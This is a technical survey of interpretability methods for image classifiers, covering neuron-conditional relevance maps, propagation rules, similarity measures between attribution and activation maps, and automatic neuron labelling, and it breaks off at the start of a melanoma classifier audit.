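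Maps of what made a neuron fire are sharper than activation maps enlarged to image size. They also work for neurons in fully connected layers, which have no spatial positions. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) made such maps for real neurons in areas of the macaque brain that respond mainly to bodies, to learn why some objects excite these neurons too. They predicted each neuron's response from the activations of a ResNet-50 and traced the prediction back to the pixels of the object. A plain gradient can mark pixels that would strengthen a feature the image barely contains, so they gave more weight to features that were active both for the object and for a similar picture of a monkey. The maps marked parts of objects that resemble parts of a macaque's body.

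Later layers may use a neuron's response at one position but not at another, so the neuron may not matter most where it fires most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues found an example in the first layer of a ResNet-34 trained to classify birds. Filters 38 and 55 both responded strongly to the green parts of an image, but filter 38's relevance was highest on a green patch, while filter 55's was highest on the bird's yellow feathers.

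### The leading neuron in each region

With a map for every neuron, one can also find which neurons contributed most in a chosen region by adding up each neuron's map over the region's pixels and ranking the totals. A concept atlas does this across the whole image, region by region. Achtibat and colleagues divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, colour each patch by its top-ranked neuron, and add dots in the colour of the second-ranked neuron. An atlas can also rank the neurons at every pixel, which picks out smaller features but tends to be noisy.

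The atlas of the Northern Flicker is more informative than the ordinary map, which mainly highlighted the bird's head. The most relevant channels at the head were ones that people had named "red spot" and "black eyes" after looking at other images in which those channels were relevant. Two "dots" channels were the most relevant over most of the upper body, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature overall. It probably stood out less in the ordinary map for the same reason as the dog's fur. The "red spot" channel was also the second most relevant at the tail, which has a red stripe.

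In another example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks". The five leading channels responded to the man's upper body, skin and hair, and to the water. None was specific to the trunks, which suggests that the model relied on the surroundings.

An atlas shows which channels have the most relevance in each region, but not how large their shares are. In a photograph of a cat, some relevance fell on flowers at the bottom edge. The top two channels there, which responded to flowerpots and pasture, held only 6.1% and 5.4% of the region's relevance, so an atlas showing only two channels per patch would leave out the channels that held nearly nine tenths of it.

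### How a neuron draws on lower ones

A mask can keep several neurons, and several layers can have masks. Keeping two neurons in the same layer gives the sum of their maps, which works like a logical OR. Keeping one neuron in each of two layers works like a logical AND, because only the relevance that passes through both neurons remains.

Masks also show which neurons in the layer below contributed to a given neuron. The mask keeps only that neuron's relevance, which is then passed down one layer and divided among the neurons that feed into it. Achtibat and colleagues draw the largest shares as a graph. One example is filter 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they call "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, its relevance went to filters for horizontal wood and for brown, knobby surfaces, and to others for colourful feathers and threads. In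 this image, the filter combined signs of a branch with signs of plumage, but a different animal could activate it through other lower-layer filters.

People can use such a graph to correct the name they give to a neuron. A filter named "animal in dry grassland" contributed to the classification of a leopard. Most of its relevance went to filters for vegetation, but part of it went to a filter for dotted textures, which had detected the leopard's coat.

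Each further layer takes extra backward passes. If the relevance of the wood and feather filters is passed down together, it mixes in the next layer, and one can no longer tell which lower filters contributed to which of the two. Achtibat and colleagues therefore run a separate pass for each filter they keep. Keeping three filters at each step triples the number of passes from one layer to the next.

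### Relevance across several layers

Following the most relevant neurons down from layer to layer can miss the most relevant combination. Suppose neuron P holds 60% of a layer's relevance and draws equally on three lower neurons, while Q holds 40% and draws on only one. The search starts with P and finds a pair that holds 20% of the relevance, although the pair containing Q has 40%. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* and define the relevance of a combination directly.

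Their basic unit is a walk, a path from a pixel to an output that visits one neuron in every layer. In a network with two hidden layers, its relevance is

R(pixel, n₁, n₂, class) = R(pixel | n₁) · R(n₁ | n₂) · R(n₂ | class) · R(class).

Here R(n₁ | n₂) is the share of n₂'s relevance that goes to n₁. The shares add up to one, and so do the relevances of all the walks. The joint relevance of any set of neurons is the total relevance of the walks that pass through them. Relevances follow the same rules as probabilities, except that they can be negative.

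The familiar quantities are special cases of R. R(pixel, class) gives the ordinary attribution map, R(neuron, class) gives a neuron's contribution, and R(pixel, neuron, class) gives the neuron-conditional map. Adding a second neuron from another layer gives a map of where the two mattered together. In three photographs, the map for VGG-16's most relevant pair of channels highlighted a bird's head in one, whales' fins in another and a tench's body in the third.

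Xiong and colleagues tested joint relevance against ablation. For neurons a and b, they measured

S − S(without a) − S(without b) + S(without both),

which is zero if the effects of the two removals simply add up. Over 100 ImageNet images, the joint relevance of pairs of VGG-16 channels had a correlation of 0.53 with this interaction. The effect of removing both channels had a correlation of 0.04, and the sum of their separate relevances had almost none.

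The gap is so large partly because neither alternative measures an interaction. When the units were groups of positions instead of channels, joint relevance had a smaller lead over ablation, 0.40 to 0.34. Joint relevance is still useful as an estimate because ablation would need a separate run for each pair of channels, and two layers of 512 channels each have 262,144 pairs.

Making the shares add up to one also keeps relevance comparable between layers. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80. Without normalisation, relevance grew very large in the early steps, because the rule they chose multiplies the relevance it passes on by 1.5 each time. Most of the common rules keep the total roughly constant anyway, so normalisation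 would change much less for an ordinary image classifier.

### What vision transformers need

A neuron-conditional map requires propagating relevance all the way back to the pixels. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, notes that standard propagation rules often fail in transformers. Attention weights are no substitute because, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains, a token can receive high attention without being important for the class.

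Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce most current vision transformers to four kinds of operation, each with its own rule:

| Operation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | A layer's weights | Divide relevance according to what each input sent |
| Product of two quantities that depend on the image | Attention weights times values | Split relevance between the two, or treat one as fixed |
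| Normalisation or gating | Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor or gate as fixed |
| Reindexing | Cutting the image into windows | Move relevance along with the numbers |

The rule for normalisation matters because scaling all of a normalisation layer's inputs by the same factor doesn't change its output, so activation times gradient adds up to exactly zero over those inputs. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP, an earlier propagation method for transformers, to five newer designs for which it lacks some rules. The relevance at the pixels added up to zero on four of them and to three times the class score on the fifth.

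The highest point of these maps still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of the images, so a sensible-looking map doesn't guarantee that a neuron's share of the decision is meaningful. With all the rules in place, the pixels received between 13% and 77% of the class score. Reading a neuron's contribution at its own layer is safer than adding up its map at the pixels.

In attention, the values carry content from one token to another, and the weights determine how much of it arrives. AttnLRP sends relevance back through both, including through the softmax that produces the weights. In a test by Nishankar and colleagues, only 29% of the relevance remained after this, compared with 82% when they treated the weights as fixed and used only the values. However, the AttnLRP version located objects better on the base vision transformer. With fixed weights, a neuron also gets credit only for the content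 it passes on, not for directing attention to the right patch.

Relevance propagation needs one more rule for the nonlinear function φ in the MLP blocks. The usual rule, described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), gives each neuron the same relevance before and after φ. Early versions of relevance propagation for transformers used special rules only in the attention blocks.

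Nishankar and colleagues map which parts of an image contributed to a model's whole decision, but the same backward pass can map a single MLP neuron's contribution if a mask is applied to that neuron. A neuron in the last block affects the decision only through the class token, so its map depends heavily on the rule used to propagate attributions through attention.

### Dependence on the propagation rule

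Even in a convolutional network, the rule can change what a map shows. Suppose that a neuron computes p − q from p = 5 and q = 1, and has a relevance of 1. Four common rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Positive weights count 25% extra (γ = 0.25) | 1.19 | −0.19 |
| Only positive weights count | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares for all inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

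Each row adds up to 1, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. The map shows q as evidence against the class, as irrelevant, or as evidence for it, depending on the rule.

For VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues follow Achtibat and colleagues in splitting relevance equally at the pixels and using only positive weights in the convolutional layers. These rules make the maps smoother, but a filter that inhibits another receives none of that filter's relevance, so a composition graph made with them cannot show the inhibition.

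Nishankar and colleagues use the γ rule and acknowledge that, in every model, the value of γ affects how well their maps locate objects. Their theory does not determine which value to use. A location deserves more trust if it appears under several reasonable rules than if it appears under only one.

### Hundreds of maps for one layer

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each image and class has 512 neuron-conditional maps. Achtibat and colleagues computed all 512 in 8 to 12 seconds on a single graphics card, but that is too many to read for every image. Most of their examples show the top five channels. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the leading channel held 5.8% of the relevance, so the top five could hold at most 29%.

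Even five maps can be hard to interpret. For a koala, four of the five leading channels pointed to the face, and it was unclear what each contributed. For a maze of green hedges, four of the five responded to stripes or parallel lines, and all of them marked the paths. Achtibat and colleagues suggest grouping similar channels, or choosing a region of the image and looking only at the channels that point to it.

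## Comparing attribution maps with neurons' activation maps

Reading hundreds of neuron-conditional maps is impractical. A possible shortcut is to compute a single attribution map, record every neuron's activation map for the same image, and rank the neurons by how closely their activation maps match the attribution map. For example, the attribution map for the Northern Flicker highlights the bird's head, so a neuron that is active only on the head would seem like a good candidate for having influenced the decision.

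Comparing attribution maps with neurons' activation maps takes at least as much computation as scoring every neuron by activation times gradient, but it is more flexible. The attribution map can come from any method, including those that only alter pixels and never use the network's internals, or a person can draw the region by hand. However, activation maps don't show what later layers do with a neuron's response.

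### Measures of similarity

The activation map has values a₁, …, aₙ, and the attribution map has values m₁, …, mₙ at the same n positions.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. We keep the positions where each map exceeds a threshold, which gives two sets P and Q, and divide the number of positions they share by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|.

Cosine similarity uses the values themselves:

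cos = Σ aᵢmᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σmᵢ²).

The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two maps after subtracting each map's mean. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank within its own map, then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. In a small window, let μ be a map's mean, σ² its variance and σₐₘ the covariance of the two maps. Then

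SSIM = [2μₐμₘ / (μₐ² + μₘ²)] · [2σₐₘ / (σₐ² + σₘ²)],

averaged over all windows. In practice, small constants keep the denominators away from zero.

Mutual information measures how much the value of one map at a position tells us about the value of the other. We sort the values into bins, count how often each pair of bins occurs, and compute

I = Σ p(a, m) · log₂[p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

Of these measures, only SSIM takes neighbouring positions into account. With the others, a neuron that fires one cell to the left of the highlighted region may score no better than one that fires in the opposite corner.

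Some evidence on which measures to trust comes from the related task of judging whether a verbal label fits a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 measures by checking whether the score drops when a correct explanation loses some of its labels or gains wrong ones. Correlation, cosine and IoU passed, but recall and the AUC failed. Recall is the share of a neuron's active positions that a region covers, so it can't fall when the region grows, and a region covering the whole image gets a perfect score. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) had earlier compared IoU with the AUC to show IoU's limitations, but the AUC is a poor replacement because it failed the 2025 tests. On final-layer neurons, whose correct labels are known, correlation and cosine were among the best measures.

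### Similarity in the three-neuron network

In the three-neuron network, the class map is (2, 0, 2, 2). Neurons A and B both have the activation map (4, 0, 0, 0), and C has (0, 0, 2, 2). For A, the cosine is 8 / (4 × 3.46) = 0.58. The other results are as follows, with SSIM computed in one window and mutual information in bits:

| Measure | What it ignores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 0 | How far a value exceeds the threshold | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
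| Cosine | The overall scale of each map | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Pearson correlation | The scale, and any constant added to a map | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation | Everything except the order of the values | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | How values are arranged within a window | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Mutual information | Whether the maps rise together or in opposition | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
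| *Contribution* | | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |

Every measure wrongly ranks B equal to A, although B counts against the class, and ranks C above A, although A and C contribute equally.

The first mistake follows from how the class map is built. It is a weighted sum of all the activation maps, so the top half of the cosine formula splits into one term for the neuron itself and one for each neuron that overlaps with it:

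Σ fₖM = wₖ Σ fₖ² + Σⱼ wⱼ Σ fₖfⱼ, with j running over the other neurons.

For B, the first term is −0.5 × 16 = −8, and the overlap with A adds 1 × 16 = 16. B therefore looks similar to the class map only because A fires in the same place.

The second mistake comes from dividing by the length of the activation map. A and C both have a numerator of 8, but A's length is 4 and C's is 2.83. All of A's activation is at one position, whereas the class map is spread over three, so C scores higher.

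A neuron that contributes nothing can even rank first. Suppose we add a neuron D with an activation of 1 at every position and a class weight of 0. The class map stays the same, yet D gets a cosine of 0.87 and an IoU of 0.75, both higher than C's. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also warns that cosine is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Pearson correlation avoids this problem, since it is undefined for a flat map. Mutual information has a different weakness, as it gives its highest score, 0.81 bits, to a neuron that fires only at position 2, the only position where the class map is zero.

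Comparing the class map with neuron-conditional maps instead of activation maps corrects the sign. The cosines are then 0.58 for A, −0.58 for B and 0.82 for C. But their sizes still don't match the neurons' contributions, because B contributes only half as much as A and C contributes no more than A.

If a neuron's activation map is similar to the attribution map, the neuron was active where attribution is high. That may be enough to list candidate neurons, but not to tell whether later layers used a neuron's response at all, or whether it raised or lowered the class score and by how much. The list may also miss neurons that matter, especially those that respond to something small.

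### Resizing, normalising and negative values

An attribution map and a neuron's activation map usually differ in size. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, while its usual input image has 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging the activation map to match produces 50,176 numbers from only 196 measurements, so a correlation across pixels looks far more certain than it is. An attribution map that traces an object's outline will also differ from any smoothly enlarged activation map. It is generally better to add up the attributions within each of the 196 cells, or to compute them at the neuron's own layer.

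Normalising can also change the result. If we scale the maps in the small network to a maximum of 1, the SSIM for A falls from 0.25 to 0.20, while the cosine and both correlations stay the same. Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 is riskier because it also subtracts the minimum. An attribution map of (1, −1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), so two irrelevant positions look half relevant.

Negative attributions cause the most trouble. Suppose that B's class weight is −2 instead of −0.5. The class map is then (−4, 0, 2, 2), and A still contributes +1. The cosines depend on what we do with the −4:

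| Negative values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0.58 |
| Set them to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop the minus sign | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

A supports the class equally in all three rows, but it ranks last in two of them and ties for first in the other. Grad-CAM's ReLU corresponds to the second row, so a ranking based on Grad-CAM can miss a neuron when another neuron outweighs its evidence.

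Comparing an attribution map with a neuron's activation map can be meaningless in the last block of a vision transformer, where only the class token still affects the score. The neuron's activations at the image patches could match the attribution map perfectly without affecting the score.

### Network Dissection

IoU is well known in this field from Network Dissection, which compares activation maps with regions that people have labelled. Bau and colleagues merged five labelled datasets into one called Broden, and tested each neuron against 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each neuron, they set a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The pixels of the enlarged activation map that exceed the threshold form a mask Mₖ(x) for each image x. If L(x) is the region labelled with a concept, then

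IoU = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

The strict threshold limits how high the scores can go, so that cut-off is less lenient than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the neuron's mask covers 0.5%, the IoU is at most 0.1, even if the whole mask lies on the concept.

The threshold also makes the method unsuitable for single images, because on a 14 by 14 grid it leaves an average of about one active position per image. Setting the threshold within each image, for example to keep the top fifth of its positions, solves this but produces a mask even for neurons that hardly responded.

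Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each neuron most. They used AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and counted only neurons whose meaning people had agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the Broden dataset has too few simple colours and textures, and a neuron can't get a good label if what it detects is missing from the dataset.

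In a second test, Bau and colleagues checked whether individual neurons match concepts better than random combinations of neurons do. They used a rotation that preserves all the information to replace the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%, so the overlap with labelled regions reflects a property of the individual neurons, not just the information in the layer as a whole.

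However, the match depends on which activations we count. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into several ranges and found different labels for different ranges. Their preliminary experiments suggested that networks use several of these in their decisions, so the top 0.5% of activations gives only a partial view of the neuron.

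La Rosa and colleagues also recommend reporting other measures alongside IoU, such as the share of the region that the neuron covers and the share of the neuron's active positions that lie inside the region. In the small network, all the activity of both A and C lies inside the class map's active area, but A covers a third of that area and C covers two thirds. From IoU alone, we could not tell whether A's low score comes from its small size or from firing in the wrong place.

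*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that even good overlap does not show whether removing the neuron would affect how the network handles the concept.

### Published work close to the idea

No published study seems to rank neurons by the plain similarity between their activation maps and an attribution map, and then check whether the top neurons contribute most. Several studies come close, but they replace either the activation maps or the attribution map with a different kind of map.

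In *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022), the user highlights a region of the image. The system computes the IoU between this region and every neuron's activation map, and enlarges the dots of neurons with an IoU above 0.2 in a scatter plot. The user can then view the images that most activate one of these neurons, and label the neuron if the images show something consistent. This use of similarity is sensible because it only suggests candidate neurons. But the user checks only what a neuron responds to, not whether it affected the model's assessment.

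Research on networks that predict where people look has used eye movements in place of attribution maps. *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) scores each neuron by the values of its normalised activation map at the points where people looked, and keeps the neurons that score above a cut-off. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) uses a similar score for each labelled region of an image. Both find neurons that respond where people look, but these may not be the neurons that matter most for the network's output.

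The most closely related method summarises neuron-conditional maps. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) compute these maps for each photograph, using the 300 neurons in a ResNet-34 that are most relevant to a bird species. They condense the 300 maps into ten with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each original map by adding the ten non-negative maps in different proportions. Then they measure the cosine similarity between each condensed map and each original map.

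The resulting list of 300 similarities connects a condensed map to particular neurons and makes different photographs comparable. If one waxwing faces left and another faces right, the maps of their wing stripes won't overlap, but both should resemble the activation maps of the same neurons.

Because both sides of this comparison are relevance maps, a neuron can't score well just by being active in the right place. But the factorisation doesn't allow negative values, so it can't represent evidence against the species.

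Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the maps on 300 photographs of five bird species, in which an annotator had outlined the features listed in a birdwatching guide. For each feature, they took the highest IoU among a method's maps. The full set of 300 maps scored highest on average, followed by the ten condensed maps. The maps of the ten most relevant neurons scored much lower because many of them marked the same feature. A ranking by similarity would probably have this problem too, since maps that resemble the same map also tend to resemble each other.

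The test measures agreement with a birdwatching guide, but the network may divide a bird into different features. It treated two white wing stripes as separate features, though the guide lists them as one, and it combined an orange beak with a striped crown, which the guide lists separately. These mismatches lowered the IoU even when the maps marked the right pixels. The best threshold also varied widely between methods and species, from 0 to 200 on a scale that ends at 255.

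### Four filters that respond to buttons

The tie between A and B also occurs in real networks. Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons with similar activation maps in a VGG-16. For each pair of filters q and p, they computed the cosine similarity between the two filters' activation maps on each reference image of q and averaged the results. They did the same with the reference images of p, then took the mean of the two averages.

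This put the four button neurons mentioned earlier, filters 7, 94, 357 and 446, in one cluster. Their reference images even include roofing shingles. On a photograph of a remote control, all four respond to the same diagonal strip of buttons, so it would be natural to merge them as redundant. But the network uses them differently:

| Filter | Responds mainly to | For "remote control" | For "laptop computer" |
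|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Supports | Opposes |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Opposes | Supports |
| 446 | A mix of round and angular buttons | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

Filter 446 is highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard". If the attribution map for "remote control" highlights the buttons, a ranking by similarity could give all four filters high scores. The ranking would then not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, or either from an almost irrelevant filter.

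### HINT

One way to avoid this is to use the attribution map only to choose positions, and to score the neurons by a different method. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) does this for concepts at several levels of generality, such as "husky", "canine", "mammal" and "animal".

One method computes attributions for a concept at a hidden layer, combines the channels at each position into one number, and scales the result from 0 to 1. Positions at or above 0.5 form the concept's "responsible region", and the rest count as background. Each position has a list of activations, one per neuron. The method trains a linear classifier to distinguish the lists in the concept's regions from those in other concepts' regions and the background. It then gives each neuron a Shapley value that measures how much the neuron helps this classifier.

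A neuron can therefore score well even if its activation map doesn't resemble the attribution map, because it can also help by being inactive in the region and active elsewhere. A similarity measure would miss or penalize this pattern.

The results suggest that these scores can be used to find useful neurons. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 neurons of a VGG-19 layer and used them to locate objects. Neurons with high Shapley values worked better than random neurons or those with the largest classifier weights. On ImageNet, a classifier using the best 10% of neurons in a VGG-16 layer located the object correctly in 64.7% of images, compared with 52.0% for the best earlier method they list. Using 80% of the neurons gave 62.6%, so a small share was enough. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 59.7% with 10% of the neurons to 70.7% with 80%, which suggests that the information is spread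 across more neurons in that network.

But the Shapley values describe the added classifier, not the network's own decision. A neuron may carry information about birds that helps the added classifier, even if the network makes little use of that information to recognise birds. HINT also takes absolute values when it computes the scores, so the scores don't show whether a neuron counts for or against a concept.

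### WWW

Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, bring contribution into the map itself. They score each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times gradient, choose the neurons with the highest scores, and add up their activation maps with the scores as weights:

M(x) = Σₖ |cₖ| · fₖ(x).

This reduces the influence of neurons that are active but hardly affect the output. However, taking the absolute value counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. With all three neurons of the small network, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, and the heatmap is (6, 0, 2, 2) instead of (2, 0, 2, 2). Position 1 looks three times as important as position 3, although the class map gives them the same value.

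Another option is to leave out neurons that count against the class. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) does this in a variant of class activation mapping that uses only channels with positive importance. Dropping B from the small network gives (4, 0, 2, 2). This map still exaggerates position 1 because nothing offsets A, so reproducing the class map requires the signed weights.

The weights in WWW already include the neuron's activation, so the activation counts twice. Doubling a neuron's activation would double both its weight and its map, and make its part of the heatmap four times as large.

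Ahn and colleagues use these heatmaps to judge whether a prediction is reliable. They make one heatmap with the weights for the image and another with the average weights for images of the predicted class, then compare the two by cosine similarity. A low similarity means that the network relied on an unusual set of neurons for that class, although the comparison can only show this if it changed the highlighted regions.

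For a correctly classified image of a tench, a kind of fish, the same neuron ranked first in the image's list and the class's list. The image's third most important neuron was missing from the class's list, but the heatmaps were very similar. For one misclassified image, the heatmap similarity was only 0.19 with the predicted class and 0.47 with the correct class.

The method also worked well on a larger scale. On the ImageNet validation images, low heatmap similarity identified a ResNet-50's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.808 for a low top softmax probability. This is good evidence that heatmap similarity can warn of mistakes, but not that the neurons in the heatmap caused the mistakes, since an unusual pattern may reflect a difficult image.

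### Safeguards for similarity rankings

A similarity score means little without an unrelated neuron's score for comparison. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cosine between two such maps is never negative and can be high by chance. Two maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The chosen neurons should therefore score higher than random neurons from the same layer, preferably ones with similar average activation.

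Choosing the best of many neurons also inflates the score. In a layer of 512 unrelated neurons with 196 independent positions each, the highest Pearson correlation with the attribution map would be roughly 0.2. But neighbouring positions usually have similar values. If this leaves the equivalent of only 20 independent positions, the highest correlation would be about 0.6. The best real neuron should therefore be compared with the best of equally many random maps.

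This problem also affects maps drawn after the selection. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which studies networks that read DNA sequences, uses statistical tests to select groups of units and then draws neuron-conditional maps for them. It calls the maps descriptive and does not claim to control errors in them, because they cover only the selected groups and the inputs with the most relevance.

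Testing many images helps rule out chance matches, as long as the images aren't chosen to suit each neuron. *What Catches the Eye?* averages each neuron's five best scores, which favours neurons that match very well on a few images and poorly on the rest. Photographs also tend to have the main object near the centre, so a neuron that responds mostly at the centre will resemble many attribution maps. One can check for this by comparing the neuron's activation map on one image with the attribution maps of other images. If the similarity hardly drops, it comes from the usual layout of photographs. The shuffled AUC, a measure from eye-movement research, makes a similar correction, and *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) includes it among its measures for comparing saliency maps.

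The choice of attribution map also matters, and looking plausible is a poor reason to choose one. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, studied networks that infer mental states from brain scans. They found that methods whose maps looked most like the results of a standard statistical analysis were generally less faithful to the network. If the ranking of neurons changes a lot between reasonable attribution methods, the similarity scores are weak evidence about any particular neuron.

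Finally, every similarity score should appear next to the neuron's signed contribution to each class of interest. This would separate A from B in the small network, and filter 357 from filters 7 and 94 in VGG-16. Summing each neuron-conditional map over one part of the image shows more directly than similarity which neurons mattered there.

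## What the identified neuron detects

Filters 7 and 94 of VGG-16 counted in favour of "remote control", and their neuron-conditional maps marked the buttons. The maps alone don't show whether the filters respond to round shapes, rows of small objects or something else that buttons have in common. Researchers therefore look at reference images, which are dataset images chosen to show either what a neuron responds to or what the network uses it for. These two criteria can select different images, which can lead researchers to give the same neuron different names.

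### Choosing reference images by activation or relevance

The usual method, activation maximisation, ranks the images in a dataset by how strongly the neuron responds and keeps the top few. Achtibat and colleagues rank them by the neuron's relevance to a class instead, and call this relevance maximisation, or RelMax. If p runs over the positions in an image, the ranking scores for channel k are

activation score = Σₚ fₖ(p), relevance score = Σₚ Rₖ(p).

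Either score can also use the largest value instead of the sum. The sum favours images that contain the feature in many places, while the largest value favours images with one strong response, which may come from a detail that is hard to spot.

In the last layer of a network with average pooling, activation and relevance rank the images identically for any single class the neuron supports, because relevance there is activation times a fixed positive number. In other layers the rankings can differ, because a strong activation may have little effect on the class score.

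Achtibat and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that had classified a photograph as "safe". The attribution map highlighted a watermark across the middle of the image, and they looked up the filters with the most relevance there. The images that activated these filters most showed white strokes of various kinds, while the images in which the filters were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters. So the filters respond to white strokes, and the network mainly uses them to detect writing.

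They then ranked the images for one of these filters, number 361, within each class. For "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", the top images contained similar watermarks, some of them barely visible. For "puma", the filter detected the whiskers, and for "spider web", the web itself. "Watermark detector" is therefore a fair description of what the filter does for "safe", but not of the filter as a whole. The network still recognised the safe with the watermark filters switched off.

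Relevance is the better criterion for explaining one decision, because it selects images in which the network used the neuron for the same class. Activation is better for describing everything the neuron responds to, and it doesn't depend on a propagation rule.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether reference images help people without special training. They trained one model to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations of the models' decisions and had to say whether the border had mattered, with 25 people for each type of explanation:

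| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-conditional maps with RelMax images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did no better than guessing but were the most confident. Those who saw neuron-conditional maps with reference images did best, yet rated their explanations the least clear. The study doesn't show how much RelMax itself helped, because no group saw the same maps with images chosen by activation.

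### Synthetic images

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching the dataset for one. It starts from noise, computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. Since the result doesn't have to resemble any photograph, the method can separate features that always appear together in the dataset.

Synthetic images often look unnatural. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use real images because synthetic ones often lie outside the range of the network's training data, so we may learn little about its normal behaviour from its response to them.

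Newer methods use an image generator to keep the pictures realistic. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a description and a generator draws five pictures of it. The description's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another description, and the process repeats for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and reached "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more. The method produces a name for the neuron as well as pictures.

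### Automatic labels

Naming neurons by hand is slow, so researchers have developed automatic methods. Most use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and gives an image and its description similar vectors. WWW, described earlier for its heatmaps, also labels neurons with CLIP.

Dreyer and colleagues' method, SemanticLens, gives every neuron a position in CLIP's space. It takes the images that activate the neuron most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops each to the part that caused the activation. The average of the crops' CLIP vectors becomes the neuron's vector vₖ. For a candidate label with vector t, the score is

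score = cos(t, vₖ) − cos(t₀, vₖ),

where t₀ is the vector of an empty text. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, or no label if even that score is too low.

We can also search in the other direction, by entering a word and retrieving the neurons closest to it. In a ResNet-50, a search for "person" found a neuron that detects dark skin, and relevance scores showed that the network used it to recognise steel drums. The label alone would not have revealed this problem, since a network may legitimately detect skin colour.

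Labels based only on the most activating images can be wrong when two things tend to appear together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (*Contrastive Semantic Projection*, 2026) found a unit that existing methods labelled "spider" or "garden spider", although it responded to spider webs. Most of its top images contained both a spider and a web, but one showed a web without a spider.

To correct such labels, they pair each top image with a very similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If a and b are the CLIP vectors of the two images, each of length 1, the method replaces a with

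a − γ (a · b) b.

Suppose CLIP's space had only two directions, "web" and "spider". A top image with both might have the vector a = (0.6, 0.8), and its partner, a spider without a web, the vector b = (0, 1). Their dot product a · b is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), which leaves only "web".

On a ResNet-50, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured how strongly those images activated the neuron. The new labels did modestly better than SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect, another CLIP-based method, but their images still averaged only 34% of the neuron's highest activation, compared with 28% and 31% respectively.

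The subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the partner images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the method removed what elephants share with other animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, which all have similar CLIP embeddings, full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens when both chose from the same basic list of diagnoses.

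### An audit of a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues combined labels with relevance scores to check whether a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions relies on the kinds of signs doctors use or on accidental features of the photographs. Doctors look for asymmetry, irregular borders, unusual colours, large diameter and change over time, known as the ABCDE rule.

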